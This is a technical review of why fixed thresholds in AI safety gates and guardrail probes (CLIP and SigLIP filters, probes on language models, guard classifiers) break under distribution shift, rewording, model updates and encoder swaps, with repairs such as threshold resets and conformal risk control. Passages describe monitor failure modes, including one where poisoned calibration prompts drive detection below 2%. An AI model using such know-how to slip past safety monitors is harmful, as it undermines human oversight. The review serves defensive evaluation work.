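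| Cosine | Safe images | Unsafe images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 5 | 80 |
| 0.28 | 35 | 15 |
| 0.21 | 60 | 5 |

At 0.26, the gate now blocks 40% of safe images and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising the threshold to 0.30 restores the original rates of 5% and 80%. The AUROC is 0.91.

In a ranking collapse, they might look like this:

| Cosine | Safe images | Unsafe images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.28 | 35 | 37 |
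| 0.21 | 60 | 55 |

The gate again blocks 40% of safe images, and a threshold of 0.30 again reduces this to 5%. But at that threshold the gate detects only 8% of unsafe images, hardly more than the 5% it would detect by blocking 5% of all images at random. The AUROC is 0.53, so no other threshold would do much better.

The safe columns of the two tables are identical. An operator who labels only safe images can measure the false-positive rate and reset the threshold, but needs labelled unsafe images from the new setting to tell which failure has occurred.

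Unlabelled scores are a poor substitute when unsafe images are rare. At a base rate of 1%, 575 of 10,000 images would have a cosine of 0.33 in the first case and 503 in the second. A small change in the base rate could produce the same difference.

About 50 unsafe images would be enough to separate cases as different as these. If the reset gate detects 40 of the 50, the true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. If it detects 4, the true rate is probably between 3% and 19%. Finding the 50 takes the most work, because at a base rate of 1% the operator would have to check about 5,000 random images. Unsafe images that the gate has already blocked are easier to collect, but they can't be used to estimate the detection rate because the gate detected all of them.

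### From VSCBench to MSSBench and back

Zhang and colleagues found a clear ranking collapse on VSCBench (1,788 image-request pairs) and MSSBench (1,200 pairs), two benchmarks in which the risk depends on the situation. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless with a picture of fresh food but unsafe with one of spoiled food.

The researchers ran these inputs through two generative models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, without changing either model. At each of four depths, they took the list of numbers h that the model had computed and trained a linear probe on one benchmark's labels. The probe's score is

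$$s=w\cdot h+b$$

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. They placed the threshold so that 5% of safe inputs from the same benchmark scored above it, then applied the probe to the other benchmark. Two models, four depths and two directions of transfer gave 16 tests.

| Probe and threshold | False positives | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Carried from VSCBench to MSSBench | 1.7%–13.6% | 3.0%–18.5% |
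| Carried from MSSBench to VSCBench | 55%–79.5% | 60%–91% |
| Carried over, threshold reset on safe inputs | 4.2%–5.1% | 6.4%–14.4% |
| Carried over, best threshold at the 5% limit | about 5% | 6.9%–14.8% |

The detection rates in the last two rows are averages over the four depths. In the worst case for false positives, the probe flagged 79.5% of safe inputs and 91.1% of unsafe ones. Its detection rate was high mostly because it flagged most inputs, safe or unsafe. After the researchers reset the threshold, the same probe detected only 12.8% of unsafe inputs.

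Resetting the thresholds corrected the false-positive rate in all 16 tests, so the right thresholds had shifted between benchmarks. The ranking of safe and unsafe inputs had also become much worse, with AUROC between 0.48 and 0.67. Even a threshold chosen with the test labels raised the highest average detection rate only from 14.4% to 14.8%. The false-positive rates of 4.2% to 5.1% would probably be further from the target on new data, because Zhang and colleagues measured them on the same safe inputs used for the reset.

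Probes trained on the target benchmark detected 34.4% to 88.9% of unsafe inputs, but the upper end of this range is misleading. The researchers split the data by request text, so the same photograph could appear in both training and testing. This overlap affected 58.5% of MSSBench's records. Because each MSSBench photograph has the same label whatever the request, a probe could score well by recognising photographs it had already seen. A table of file sizes was enough to recover all the held-out labels.

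When the training and test sets shared no photographs, the target-trained probes detected 29.9% to 41.3%, with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90. In this fairer comparison, their detection rates were still at least double the best average for a transferred probe. The models' internal representations therefore contained useful information about the risk, but probe weights learned on one benchmark did not extract it on the other.

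A zero-shot embedding gate gets its weights from a written description instead of labels, so it can't learn a benchmark's peculiarities from its labels. Its ranking can still fail badly. In the Latent Guard tests, CLIP's text encoder ranked safe prompts above unsafe ones in about 70% of pairs on one dataset.

### Do the benchmarks mean the same thing by "unsafe"?

The two benchmarks may define "unsafe" differently, which could explain the collapse. They could cover different hazards or draw the line at different levels of risk. But both pair each request with a safe image and an unsafe one and assign the label according to the image, so the collapse can't come from one benchmark judging requests and the other judging images.

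The probes may also have learned features that have little to do with risk. If a benchmark's unsafe photographs mostly come from one kind of source, a probe can learn to recognise that source. Zhang and colleagues found obvious clues like this in three other safety benchmarks, where simple colour statistics separated safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 0.89 to 1.00. The same statistics reached only 0.59 on VSCBench and MSSBench, so any misleading clue there must be subtler. They tried to calculate how much of the transfer failure such shortcuts explained, but withdrew the result because the calculation mixed two different measures of ranking, and they leave the cause unresolved.

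The study with 15 wordings gives some reason to doubt that definitions are the main cause. UnsafeBench labels images alone and HoliSafe-Bench labels images together with requests, so their rules differ more than those of VSCBench and MSSBench, yet AUROC fell by only 0.06. The models in that study were not trained on UnsafeBench's labels, and the question specified what to judge on each benchmark. This only hints that learning from one benchmark's labels does more damage than the change of definition, because the benchmarks and most of the models differ between the studies.

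Zhang and colleagues also ran the models with an instruction that set out a written safety policy and trained probes on the resulting numbers. These probes still transferred poorly, detecting between 6.5% and 30.8% of unsafe inputs.

Relabelling the VSCBench images under MSSBench's rules would give a more direct answer. Researchers could then compute the AUROC of an MSSBench probe with both sets of labels. If the probe ranked the images well under MSSBench's rules but badly under VSCBench's, the difference in definitions would explain the poor ranking. An operator with the same problem would need to retrain the gate or rewrite its description to fit the new policy. If the probe ranked the images badly under both sets of rules, it would have learned something other than the hazard.

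### Text guards and the customary 0.5

A default threshold can fit text-only guard models poorly. For *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) collected 21,640 prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, with content specific to the region's cultures. They tested language models that output the probability that a text is unsafe, for which developers usually set the threshold at 0.5. For two models trained for this task, Google's ShieldGemma 9B and Meta's LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 peaked near a threshold of 0.1 and fell at higher thresholds.

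Both models evidently gave many harmful texts scores below 0.5. A threshold of 0.1 may still not work well elsewhere, because Tasawong and colleagues found the peak on the benchmark itself, and the share of harmful texts in a test affects which threshold maximises F1. A third model, Gemma 3 27B, had no special safety training, and its results barely changed with the threshold. It tended to flag too much, and moving the threshold would do little to correct that.

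The benchmark also defines harm differently for prompts and responses. Four annotators labelled each of the texts about local taboos and often disagreed, for example about criticism of Thailand's royal family. Tasawong and colleagues labelled texts without a clear majority "sensitive". In the tests, they counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful, reasoning that a model can still answer a delicate question carefully. A threshold tuned on the prompts therefore reflects a more lenient policy than one tuned on the responses. The three models whose scores they examined rarely gave sensitive texts middling scores, so sending texts with middling scores to human reviewers would miss most of the sensitive ones.

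Changing the language also hurt the ranking. The area under the precision–recall curve summarises precision over all thresholds, and a random score gets a value equal to the base rate. For LlamaGuard-3 8B, the area was 93.9% on general English prompts and 56.7% on English prompts about local taboos. Some of that fall may come from a lower base rate, because many of the taboo prompts were sensitive and counted as safe. Comparing languages avoids this problem because it uses the same prompts in translation. The area fell from 56.7% in English to 47.4% in the regional languages, and lowering the threshold can't recover that loss.

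Error rates can also differ widely between benchmarks in the same language. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested a text gate that blocks prompts scoring 0.5 or more. It missed 3 of 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 19 of 200 from XSTest, which sets unsafe prompts against safe ones that use similar language. The average scores were 0.98 on AdvBench and 0.87 on XSTest. A developer who tested only on AdvBench would have expected a miss rate of 0.6% but got 9.5% on XSTest.

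A threshold can miss its target by chance, without any distribution shift. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tuned a threshold on 60% of their data so that the system refused at most 10% of safe prompts, and it refused 14% of the safe prompts in the remaining 40%. That remainder contained only 100 safe prompts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 22%, and chance could explain the whole excess. The tripling of false positives on HoliSafe-Bench can't be due to chance, because both the training data and the test contained thousands of safe inputs.

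### Why wording should matter for embedding gates

An embedding gate doesn't answer a question, but its description plays a similar part. Changing the words changes the text embedding from t to t′, and the score of an image with embedding v changes by v · (t′ − t), if all embeddings have length 1. Writing v̄ for the average image embedding, this change splits into two parts:

$$v\cdot(t'-t)=\bar v\cdot(t'-t)+(v-\bar v)\cdot(t'-t)$$

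The first part on the right is the same for every image, so a new threshold can correct it, but the second differs from image to image and can change how the images rank. Rewording a description can therefore cause a threshold shift, a worse ranking or both. It can also improve the ranking if the new words describe the unsafe content better.

Direct measurements come mostly from object recognition. *Hyper3-CLIP* (2026), which trains a relative of CLIP in hyperbolic space, reports an extreme case in which changing only the template around the class names raised one version's average accuracy on pictures of food, birds and flowers from 3.3% to 42.1%. The worse template put a short prefix such as "flowers : " before the name. It may have failed because the model had trained on longer descriptions, so ordinary CLIP models may be less sensitive.

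An image embedding keeps its information even when the class description is bad. *DEFTS* (2026) compared bare class names, "a photo of a" followed by the name, and a set of hand-written templates. Better templates raised CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. The study then used labelled images to find the centre of each class within the space spanned by the text embeddings, and assigned new images to the nearest centre. The choice of template affected this method's accuracy much less. This suggests that a better description may fix a safety gate's poor ranking of inputs, which changing the threshold cannot do.

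Training on labelled examples can make the wording of class descriptions almost irrelevant. *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026) used CLIP to classify images made from fibre-optic sensor signals. With 128 labelled examples per class, changing the descriptions affected the results less than the random choice of examples did.

No study appears to have measured how much rewording a description changes the false-positive rate of a raw cosine gate with a fixed threshold. The closest measurement on unsafe images is SafeCLIP's comparison of five and ten descriptions per category, which changed the number of descriptions as well as their wording. An operator could measure the effect of rewording with little effort by writing 15 versions of the description and scoring the same labelled images with each.

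Averaging over several descriptions also takes much less compute for an embedding gate than for a generative model. *PerceptionCLIP* (2023) describes how CLIP's developers combined 80 templates, such as "a bad photo of a" and "a sculpture of a". An image's average cosine similarity to several descriptions equals the dot product of its embedding and the average text embedding. The operator can therefore compute the text average once, store it, and make only one comparison for each new image.

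A threshold may need adjusting when descriptions are averaged, because the average of different unit-length embeddings is shorter than 1. If 15 descriptions have a cosine of 0.8 with one another, their average has a length of 0.90. Rescaling it to length 1, as a cosine calculation does, raises every positive score by 11%. An image whose cosines with the 15 descriptions average 0.25 then scores 0.277, so a gate with a threshold of 0.26 blocks it.

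## Fixed thresholds after the underlying model is updated

Rewording a description changes only the text embedding in a gate's comparison, but updating the underlying model can change the score of every input, even if the descriptions and threshold stay the same. The most detailed measurements again come from trained probes on language models, so the pattern of failure carries over to a CLIP gate but the error rates don't.

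### Eighteen comparisons with a frozen threshold

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to separate harmful prompts from benign ones and set each threshold to flag at most 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the language model with its successor without changing the probe or threshold. Both models received the same prompts, so the inputs, base rate and policy did not change. For each comparison, they trained five probes and redrew the split between benign prompts used to set the threshold and those used to test it 1,000 times.

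Phase 1 of the study covers seven updates, two of them tested on a second dataset. Six replaced a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with a version trained to follow instructions. The seventh replaced the base model Llama 3 with Llama 3.1. Both models in each update received the bare prompt. Phase 2 covers nine updates, all but one of which started from a model that already followed instructions. Those models received each prompt in the chat format they were released with.

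| Change in the false-positive rate | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At least doubled | 8 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Fell by at least half | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Changed less | 1 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

The false positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12% of benign prompts, when the instruction-following version of Mistral 7B replaced its base model. AUROC fell by only 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911, and no other comparison had a larger AUROC change. The probe also caught 79% of harmful prompts, up from 40%, because their scores had risen too. Detection of harmful prompts improved in all ten comparisons in which false positives at least doubled.

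One update made the gate too lax instead. When version 0.2 of Mistral's instruction-following model replaced version 0.1, the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old level, but the miss rate rose from 26% to 64%. AUROC again barely changed, falling from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator who watched only for complaints about blocked prompts would have thought the gate had improved. Shire and Kim caution that a single case can't show how often updates make a gate too lax, and this update also changed how the model handles long texts.

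The phases also differ in how the models read the prompt, so the difference between their results doesn't prove that updates to instruction-following models are safer. In Phase 2 the probe normally used an average over the user's words. When Shire and Kim used the last position of the formatted prompt instead, which also meant choosing the probe's layer again, none of the nine false-positive rates doubled, but two updates made the probe laxer when they had not done so before.

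The content of the training may matter more than its amount. The researchers fine-tuned one Mistral model on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times its target with the safety data. Longer training did not make the problem worse. Each result comes from a single training run, but an update meant to make a model safer could raise its gate's false-positive rate more than other updates would.

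A stable flag rate on ordinary prompts can also hide a change on difficult ones. After an update to Microsoft's Phi-3 model, the probe flagged 1.2 times as many ordinary benign prompts as before, but 2.2 times as many of XSTest's safe prompts, which sound harmful.

### Two numbers that explain most of the change

Suppose the scores of benign prompts follow a bell curve with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. A threshold T that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean:

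$$T=\mu_0+2.33\,\sigma_0$$

After an update, the mean is μ₁ and the standard deviation is σ₁. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, the new false-positive rate is the part of the new curve above the old threshold:

$$F_{\text{new}}=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}\right)$$

If the mean rises by one old standard deviation and the spread stays the same, the threshold is 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean, and the rate is 9.2%. A rise of 0.27 standard deviations is enough to double the original rate. A wider spread also raises the rate, to 2.6% if σ grows by 20% and the mean doesn't move, and to 13.5% if the mean also rises by one old standard deviation.

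An update that changes the score s of every input, harmful or benign, to a + bs with b above zero is a pure threshold shift and leaves AUROC the same.

The formula also implies that false-positive rates grow by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. A rise of one standard deviation multiplies a 5% false-positive rate by 5, a 1% rate by 9 and a 0.1% rate by 18. In the study, false positives at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons at the 1% target and in five at the 5% target. Even at the 5% target, the Mistral base model's successor flagged about 26% of benign prompts.

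That 26% suggests that the spread of the scores also grew. If the scores were normally distributed and only their mean had risen, a shift large enough to raise 1% to 15% would also have raised 5% to about 36%.

Shire and Kim's own version, the two-moment model, doesn't assume a bell curve. It takes the old benign scores, shifts and stretches them to match the new mean and spread,

$$\tilde s=\mu_1+(s-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

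and counts how many reach the old threshold. The researchers recorded their predictions about how well it would fit before scoring Phase 2. Across the nine updates and seven layers of each model, the modelled change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 57 of 63 cases. A version that used only the new mean managed 46.

Many of those cases were easy because the rate hardly moved. In the 22 cases where it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was close in 17 and the mean-only version in 9. The model's inputs include the new scores of the same prompts it is tested on, so it can be used to explain a change after the update but not to forecast one.

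### An AUROC check misses the problem

An operator who keeps some benign prompts can use the bell-curve formula to check the threshold after a model update, without new labels or harmful prompts. The operator runs the benign prompts through the updated model, computes the new mean and spread, and raises an alarm if the estimated false-positive rate has at least doubled or halved.

Shire and Kim compared this check with an AUROC rule adapted from an earlier benchmark by Duan. The rule raises an alarm if AUROC falls by 0.05 or more or ends below 0.70. They tested both, along with two other methods, on 156 pairs of a Phase 1 comparison and a layer. They counted a pair as damaged if its real false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

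| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Other combinations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 0% |
| Rate estimated from mean and spread | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 45.7% |

The simple count did about as well as the estimate, so an operator could use either. Neither is exact, partly because only about 10 of the 1,000 stored prompts lie above a 1% threshold, and the count can change by several by chance. The general test caught slightly more damage but also flagged almost half of the harmless changes.

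An operator can't detect a ranking collapse by counting benign prompts, so one who has labelled harmful prompts should still apply the AUROC rule alongside the count. Shire and Kim note that AUROC fell by a median of 0.037 after light fine-tuning in Duan's benchmark, compared with about 0.009 in their own fine-tuning runs, a difference they could not explain.

### Re-setting the threshold on stored prompts

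The repair takes little work. The operator scores the stored benign prompts with the updated model and picks a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine Phase 1 comparisons, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The table shows what the results for the Mistral base model's update would mean for 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful.

| | Harmful prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged | Precision |
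|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 40 | 100 | 28% |
| After, with the old threshold | 79 | 1,497 | 5% |
| After, with the new threshold | 35 | about 99 | about 26% |

The new threshold brought false positives back to normal, but the probe then missed 65 harmful prompts instead of 60. On the second dataset, the same update and repair lowered detection from 71% to 63%. In the other Phase 1 comparisons, detection after the repair was about the same as before the update, or better. Because the repair uses only benign prompts, the operator can't tell from it which outcome occurred.

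The number of stored prompts limits how precise the new threshold can be. With 1,000 prompts, a threshold that flags the 10 highest-scoring has a true false-positive rate of roughly 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000 prompts and the top 50 flagged, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. An operator who must keep the true rate below 1% therefore has to choose a threshold that flags less than 1% of the stored prompts.

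The operator must also keep the prompts themselves, because the old scores are useless once the model changes. The prompts should come from the same population as the gate's ordinary traffic. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which matching the threshold on a different population left the false-positive rate off target. The collection must be trustworthy, because an attacker who supplies just 10 of 1,000 prompts, all harmful and high-scoring, can push the new threshold so high that the probe catches less than 2% of harmful prompts.

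Live traffic is an unreliable substitute because it includes harmful prompts, whose share can change. An operator using it would set the new threshold to flag the same share of all prompts as before the update. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic at the time of the update, this method corrected for the extra high scores as if the update had caused them, and raised the threshold too far. In the seven comparisons on the first dataset, detection fell to between 21% and 23%.

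Realignment is a more complicated repair than resetting the threshold, and it was less accurate. It learns a mapping from the new model's internal representations back to the old model's, so that the probe and threshold can stay the same. Realignment preserved the ranking in every comparison, but the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine Phase 1 comparisons with one type of mapping, and in six with another.

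### The claim that one degree of drift is enough

Earlier in the year, *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reported a much more alarming result. A toxicity classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than chance, when its embeddings rotated by about 1 degree. The paper concluded that operators must retrain such classifiers at every model update.

Sahoo and colleagues simulated model updates rather than testing a real one. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of 7,000 online comments and altered the embeddings of 2,000 others by adding random noise to each one, adding the same fixed vector to all of them, or rotating them all. They then rescaled every embedding to length 1.

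The figure of 1 degree is right only for the fixed vector. That vector has length 0.02, and adding it to an embedding of length 1 turns it by at most about 1.1 degrees. The random noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates, so its total length is about

$$0.02\times\sqrt{896}\approx0.60$$

In so many dimensions, random noise is nearly at right angles to the embedding, so noise of 0.02 rotates the embedding by about arctan(0.60), or 31 degrees. At 0.028, the next noise level in the study, the rotation is 40 degrees. The coordinates of an embedding of length 1 are typically only 0.033 in size, so noise of 0.02 is more than half as large as they are.

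The reported drop in AUROC under the fixed vector is harder to accept. With a linear score w · z + b, adding σv to every embedding changes every score by the same amount, σ(w · v), so the order of the scores stays the same. Rescaling to length 1 then multiplies all the embeddings by nearly the same factor, within about 2% of 1, so AUROC should barely change. But Sahoo and colleagues report that all three kinds of drift brought AUROC to between about 0.46 and 0.52 at the largest size tested. An error in the code or in the description of the experiment seems the most likely explanation.

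Even for random noise, the paper's own calculation doesn't predict a collapse. It assumes a typical score of size 1 and noise with a variance of 896 × 0.02², or 0.36, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79. This is below 3, the level under which, according to the paper, classification falls to chance. But the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, and it reverses a decision only if it exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, which happens about 5% of the time. For normally distributed scores, lowering AUROC from 0.87 to 0.52 would take noise with a standard deviation about 22 times that of the scores within each class.

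The paper also reports that toxic and safe comments were harder to separate in an instruction-tuned model than in a base model, and attributes this to the tuning. But the base model had 0.6 billion parameters and the tuned one 4 billion, so the difference in size could equally be the cause.

The finding about confidence is better supported. When accuracy had fallen to 51.7%, average confidence had fallen only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8. (That makes about 35% of all the test comments, though the paper gives 38.4%.) Whatever caused the errors, confidence can stay high when the answer is wrong, because a logistic classifier assigns high confidence to any score far from zero, and a disturbance can push a score from far above zero to far below it. The softmax of a two-description CLIP gate has the same form, so an operator can't use high average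 confidence as evidence that an update did no harm.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may not resemble their simulated drift. Shire and Kim tested real updates in 18 comparisons, and the ranking held up each time without retraining. But *When Safety Geometry Collapses* describes three guard models that lost much of their ability to tell harmful from benign inputs after fine-tuning on harmless data. One of them, Granite Guardian, went from refusing 85% of the time to never refusing. That fine-tuning altered the classifier itself, whereas Shire and Kim kept theirs frozen.

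### Replacing the encoder of a CLIP gate

A raw cosine gate with one description is also a linear classifier, so the bell-curve formula, the label-free check and resetting the threshold on stored safe images all apply to it directly. The mild effect on ranking may not carry over, however. In most of Shire and Kim's comparisons, the new model came from further training of the old one, so its internal numbers kept roughly the same meaning. Two CLIP models trained separately have no such connection, so the 200th number in one embedding is unrelated to the 200th in the other.

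The operator must therefore recompute the description embeddings with the new model's text encoder. Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) show the effect of mismatched encoders in *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*. They rotated the embeddings from one of a SigLIP model's two encoders, which leaves all distances among those embeddings unchanged. The share of images and captions whose correct match ranked first fell by 47.2 percentage points, the same drop as when they shuffled the captions at random. Rotating both encoders' embeddings together had no effect.

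If a gate keeps its stored text embeddings after its encoder is replaced, its scores will no longer reliably rank unsafe inputs above safe ones. The software will probably stop with an error if the old and new embeddings have different lengths, but it will run normally if both have 768 numbers. Unrelated directions in 768 dimensions typically have cosines within about 0.07 of zero, so a gate with a threshold of 0.19 might pass almost everything. To replace the encoder in Stable Diffusion's safety checker, a developer would first have needed the hidden concept words that the 2022 audit recovered, in order to recompute their embeddings.

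A general similarity score between the old and new encoders is no substitute for testing the gate. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two sets of embeddings arrange the same items, and equals 1 when the arrangements match up to rotation and scale. When Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3 in Shire and Kim's study, CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate more than tripled. The re-pairing study found one reason CKA can be so insensitive, which is that it mostly reflects broad groupings, such as skiing pictures near other skiing pictures. CKA was 0.66 when every image was given the caption of a similar image, but only 0.46 when captions were shuffled at random with 80% of the pairs left intact. A gate depends on small differences near its threshold, which CKA can miss.

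### Measured cosines in CLIP and SigLIP

The old threshold can be useless even if the updated model re-embeds the descriptions. Hessel and colleagues found that CLIP cosines generally fell between 0 and 0.4. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports an average score of 28.80 for matching images and captions in two web datasets, which is a cosine of about 0.29 at CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01.

SigLIP's cosine similarities are far lower. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) measured them for eight SigLIP models on ImageNet's validation set. The table shows three of the models.

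| Model | Average, mismatched pairs | Average, matched pairs | 95% of mismatched pairs are below | 95% of matched pairs are above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 224 pixels | −0.031 | 0.095 | 0.018 | 0.038 |
| Large, 256 pixels | −0.036 | 0.102 | 0.015 | 0.040 |
| So400m, 384 pixels | −0.002 | 0.138 | 0.049 | 0.077 |

Some of the gap between CLIP and SigLIP may come from the texts, since web captions differ from ImageNet labels. But a threshold of 0.26, or even the 0.18 to 0.22 in Stable Diffusion's checker, is well above the average similarity of matched pairs in every SigLIP model tested, so a gate that kept such a threshold would block almost nothing.

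Thresholds don't carry over within the SigLIP family either. With the base model, any threshold between 0.018 and 0.038 accepts fewer than 5% of mismatched pairs and rejects fewer than 5% of matched ones. For the so400m model, the range is 0.049 to 0.077. These ranges don't overlap, so no single threshold keeps both errors below 5% in both models. The range for a safety gate would be even narrower, because many safe images are harder to tell from unsafe ones than random mismatched pairs are from matched ones.

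Whether a gate with a fixed threshold becomes too permissive or too strict depends on which model replaces which. Suppose safe images have an average cosine of 0.17 with the unsafe description in CLIP and 0 in SigLIP, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in both. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is then 0.24 for CLIP and 0.07 for SigLIP. If an operator moves from CLIP to SigLIP and keeps 0.24, the gate passes everything, while moving from SigLIP to CLIP and keeping 0.07 blocks more than 99.9% of safe images. Failures this large are easy to notice, but a move between two similar encoders might only triple the false-positive rate, which is more likely to go undetected.

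SigLIP's learned scale and bias offer a way to turn a cosine into a probability without comparing descriptions. Bangachev and colleagues give the values for one SigLIP 2 model as about 117.8 and −12.9, so that

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-(117.8\cos(v,t)-12.9)\right)}$$

The score is 0.09 at a cosine of 0.09, 0.5 at 0.11, and 0.92 at 0.13. Using each model's own scale and bias removes some of the difference between encoders. But the models were trained to decide whether a text belonged to an image, in batches where nearly all pairs were mismatched. The score is therefore not the probability that an image violates a policy, and an operator still has to choose the threshold using safe and unsafe images.

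A softmax gate isn't affected by the general level of the cosines, but it still depends on their scale. A gap of 0.02 between the cosines of two descriptions gives a probability of 0.88 with CLIP's multiplier of 100 and 0.91 with a multiplier of 117.8. A new encoder will usually change the gap as well.

A new encoder can also shift the scores for each description by a different amount. *CLIPping the Limits* (2024), which used CLIP to search for driving scenes, found that the range of cosine distances depended on the wording of the query, independently of how well the images matched it. Its method therefore fits two bell curves to each query's scores, one for matching images and one for the rest, and derives a threshold from them. This would rarely work for a safety gate in ordinary traffic, because if only 1% of images are unsafe, they are too few to form a visible second curve. An operator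 with 17 concepts can instead reset each concept's threshold using stored safe images, then adjust one common cut-off so that the whole list blocks the intended share of images.

A newer encoder isn't always a better filter. *Leveraging Image-Text Similarity and Caption Modification for the DataComp Challenge* (2023) compared encoders by the training data each one selected when it kept its top 30% of image-caption pairs. The small CLIP ViT-B/32 selected the second-best data, ahead of much larger CLIP models that do better on standard recognition tests. In a safety gate, a stronger encoder may likewise rank unsafe images less well than the old one. To compare them fairly, the operator can set the new encoder's threshold to match the old false-positive rate, then choose the encoder that misses fewer of the same labelled unsafe images.

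## Thresholds with statistical guarantees, and monitoring after release

A threshold may still miss its target error rate after an operator resets it. In Weng and colleagues' tests, thresholds set to flag at most 5% of safe images flagged about 17% of safe inputs on another benchmark. Part of this risk comes from chance in the sample used to set the threshold, and statistical rules can limit that part exactly. The rest comes from differences between the sample and later traffic, and the limits hold only if there are no such differences.

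### A fire alarm with a chosen miss rate

Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, applied one of these rules to two small detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, which draw boxes around flames and smoke and give each box a confidence score. Both were trained on labelled images, so they are not zero-shot classifiers. The images come from the D-Fire dataset, which has 21,527 images, and the tests used its 4,306-image test set.

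An alarm needs one score per picture. Sandireddy's simplest score is the highest confidence of any box. Another combines the three most confident boxes, so several low-confidence boxes can add up. A third leaves out boxes that cover less than 0.1% of the picture.

With each picture scored by its highest-confidence detection and the usual threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of the pictures with fire or smoke and YOLOv5s missed 8.4%. Both ranked pictures about equally well, with AUROCs above 0.99, but their scores were on different scales.

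Sandireddy then split the test images at random into two halves, set the threshold using the fire and smoke images in one half, and measured errors on the other half. The table shows averages over 200 splits for the highest-confidence score.

| Limit on misses | Missed, YOLOv8n | Missed, YOLOv5s | False positives, YOLOv8n | False positives, YOLOv5s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 9.9% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
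| 5% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 9.2% | 6.9% |

The average miss rate also stayed within the limit for the other two scores. At the 5% limit, the median threshold was 0.277 for YOLOv8n and 0.420 for YOLOv5s, so no single threshold would have suited both models.

False positives rise steeply at the 1% limit because some pictures of fire or smoke score zero when the detectors find no box in them. If more than 1% of all fire and smoke pictures scored zero, the alarm could meet the limit only by going off for every picture. The score that ignores small boxes comes closer to this, with false-positive rates of 19.1% and 21.9% at the 1% limit.

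The limit applies to all fire and smoke pictures together. At the 5% limit, the alarms caught more than 99% of pictures with both fire and smoke, but only about 91% to 92% of those with smoke alone, often the first sign of a fire. An image gate that covers several unsafe concepts could likewise meet its overall limit while missing many images of one concept.

Sandireddy did not test under distribution shift. Both halves came from a random split of the same collection, so the results confirm the arithmetic but do not show that a threshold would carry over to new cameras, scenes or weather.

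### Why nine misses in 199 meets a 5% limit

The alarm's rule is a special case of conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed for any bounded error measure that moves in one direction as the threshold moves. To limit a gate's miss rate, the operator collects n unsafe examples and scores them. For each possible threshold, the operator counts the examples that the gate would miss, M, and then picks the highest threshold that satisfies

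$$\frac{M+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where α is the limit. With 199 examples and a limit of 5%, M + 1 can be at most 10, so the gate may miss 9 of them. The threshold is then the tenth-lowest of the 199 scores.

This works because, if the next unsafe input comes from the same source as the 199 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all the scores are ranked together. The gate misses the input only if its score lands in one of the lowest 10 places, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

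The argument depends only on the order of the scores. They don't have to be probabilities or be normally distributed, so the rule works for a box confidence, a raw cosine, a softmax output or the output of a trained head. For Stable Diffusion's safety checker, the operator could use as the score the largest margin by which any concept's cosine exceeds its threshold, after applying the special care adjustment.

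With fewer than 19 unsafe examples, no threshold satisfies the formula for a 5% limit, and the operator has to block everything. The operator must also decide how to compute the score before looking at the examples. If someone tries 15 wordings of a description on the same 199 images and keeps the one with the fewest errors, those images no longer represent the next image, and the guarantee fails. Choosing the wording on separate examples avoids this.

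A weak score can also meet the limit. A gate that scores images at random meets a 5% limit on misses by blocking about 95% of all images, safe or unsafe. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem, with a limit on false alarms instead of misses. Its monitors score a language model's output with a trained classifier as the text appears, and use the score to decide when to raise an alarm. False alarms stayed within the limit on two collections of harmful text. The monitors detected nearly all harmful outputs when the classifier had been trained on that kind of data, but fewer than 80% when they used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, on conversations it had not been tuned for.

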